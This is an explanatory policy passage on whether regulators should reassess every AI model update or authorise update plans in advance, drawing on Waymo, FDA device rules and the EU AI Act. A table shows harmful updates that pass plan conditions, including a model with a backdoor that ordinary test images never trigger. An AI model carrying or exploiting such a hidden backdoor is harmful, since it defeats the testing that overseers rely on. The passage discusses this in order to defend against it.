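Assessing every update from scratch can delay safety fixes. Waymo finished installing its school bus fix less than three weeks after approving it. If a new assessment had added three months, the faulty software might have stayed on the road that much longer, unless the company had restored an older version or parked the cars. Companies facing long assessments may also save up changes and release them together, which makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

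Alternatively, a company can describe its future updates in advance, along with the tests that each must pass. US law has allowed this for medical devices since 2022. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a related approach for vehicles. Regulators would examine how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes, and wouldn't need to approve each model update.

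Supporters of lighter reassessment have a good argument when changes are routine. A carmaker that retrains its traffic-sign model on every new batch of images usually keeps the same network and tests. Repeating all the paperwork might add little, and staff could use that time to examine the new model's mistakes.

But a harmful update can meet every condition in the plan.

| Condition in the plan | What could still go wrong |
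|---|---|
| Overall accuracy stays at or above 97% | Accuracy rises to 98% while the share of stop signs found falls from 99% to 87% |
| Each update loses no more than half a percentage point on stop signs | After 20 updates, the share found has fallen from 99% to 89% |
| The pump's average pressure error stays at or below 2% | The error reaches 30% in the ten hours a year when firefighters are using hydrants |
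| Accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't fall | The model has a backdoor that none of the images triggers |

In the hydrant example, the model passes because those ten hours add only about 0.03 percentage points to the year's average error. Firefighters could lose water pressure when they need it, and the model would still be well within its error limit.

Better conditions would catch some of these updates. The plan could set a separate limit for stop signs, compare every version with the one originally assessed, and include tests of emergencies such as heavy hydrant use. The plan could also expire after a year or a set number of updates. These limits are only useful with enough test data, because half a percentage point on 500 stop signs is only two or three images. A backdoor would still be hard to catch under any of these conditions, so changes to the data supplier, the base model or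 the people with access to training should require a fresh review.

The case for advance approval also depends on who approves the plan. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the limits a medical-device company proposes. Under the EU AI Act, a water company or its vendor would normally set the limits for the pump model, assess them itself and decide whether each update stays within them.
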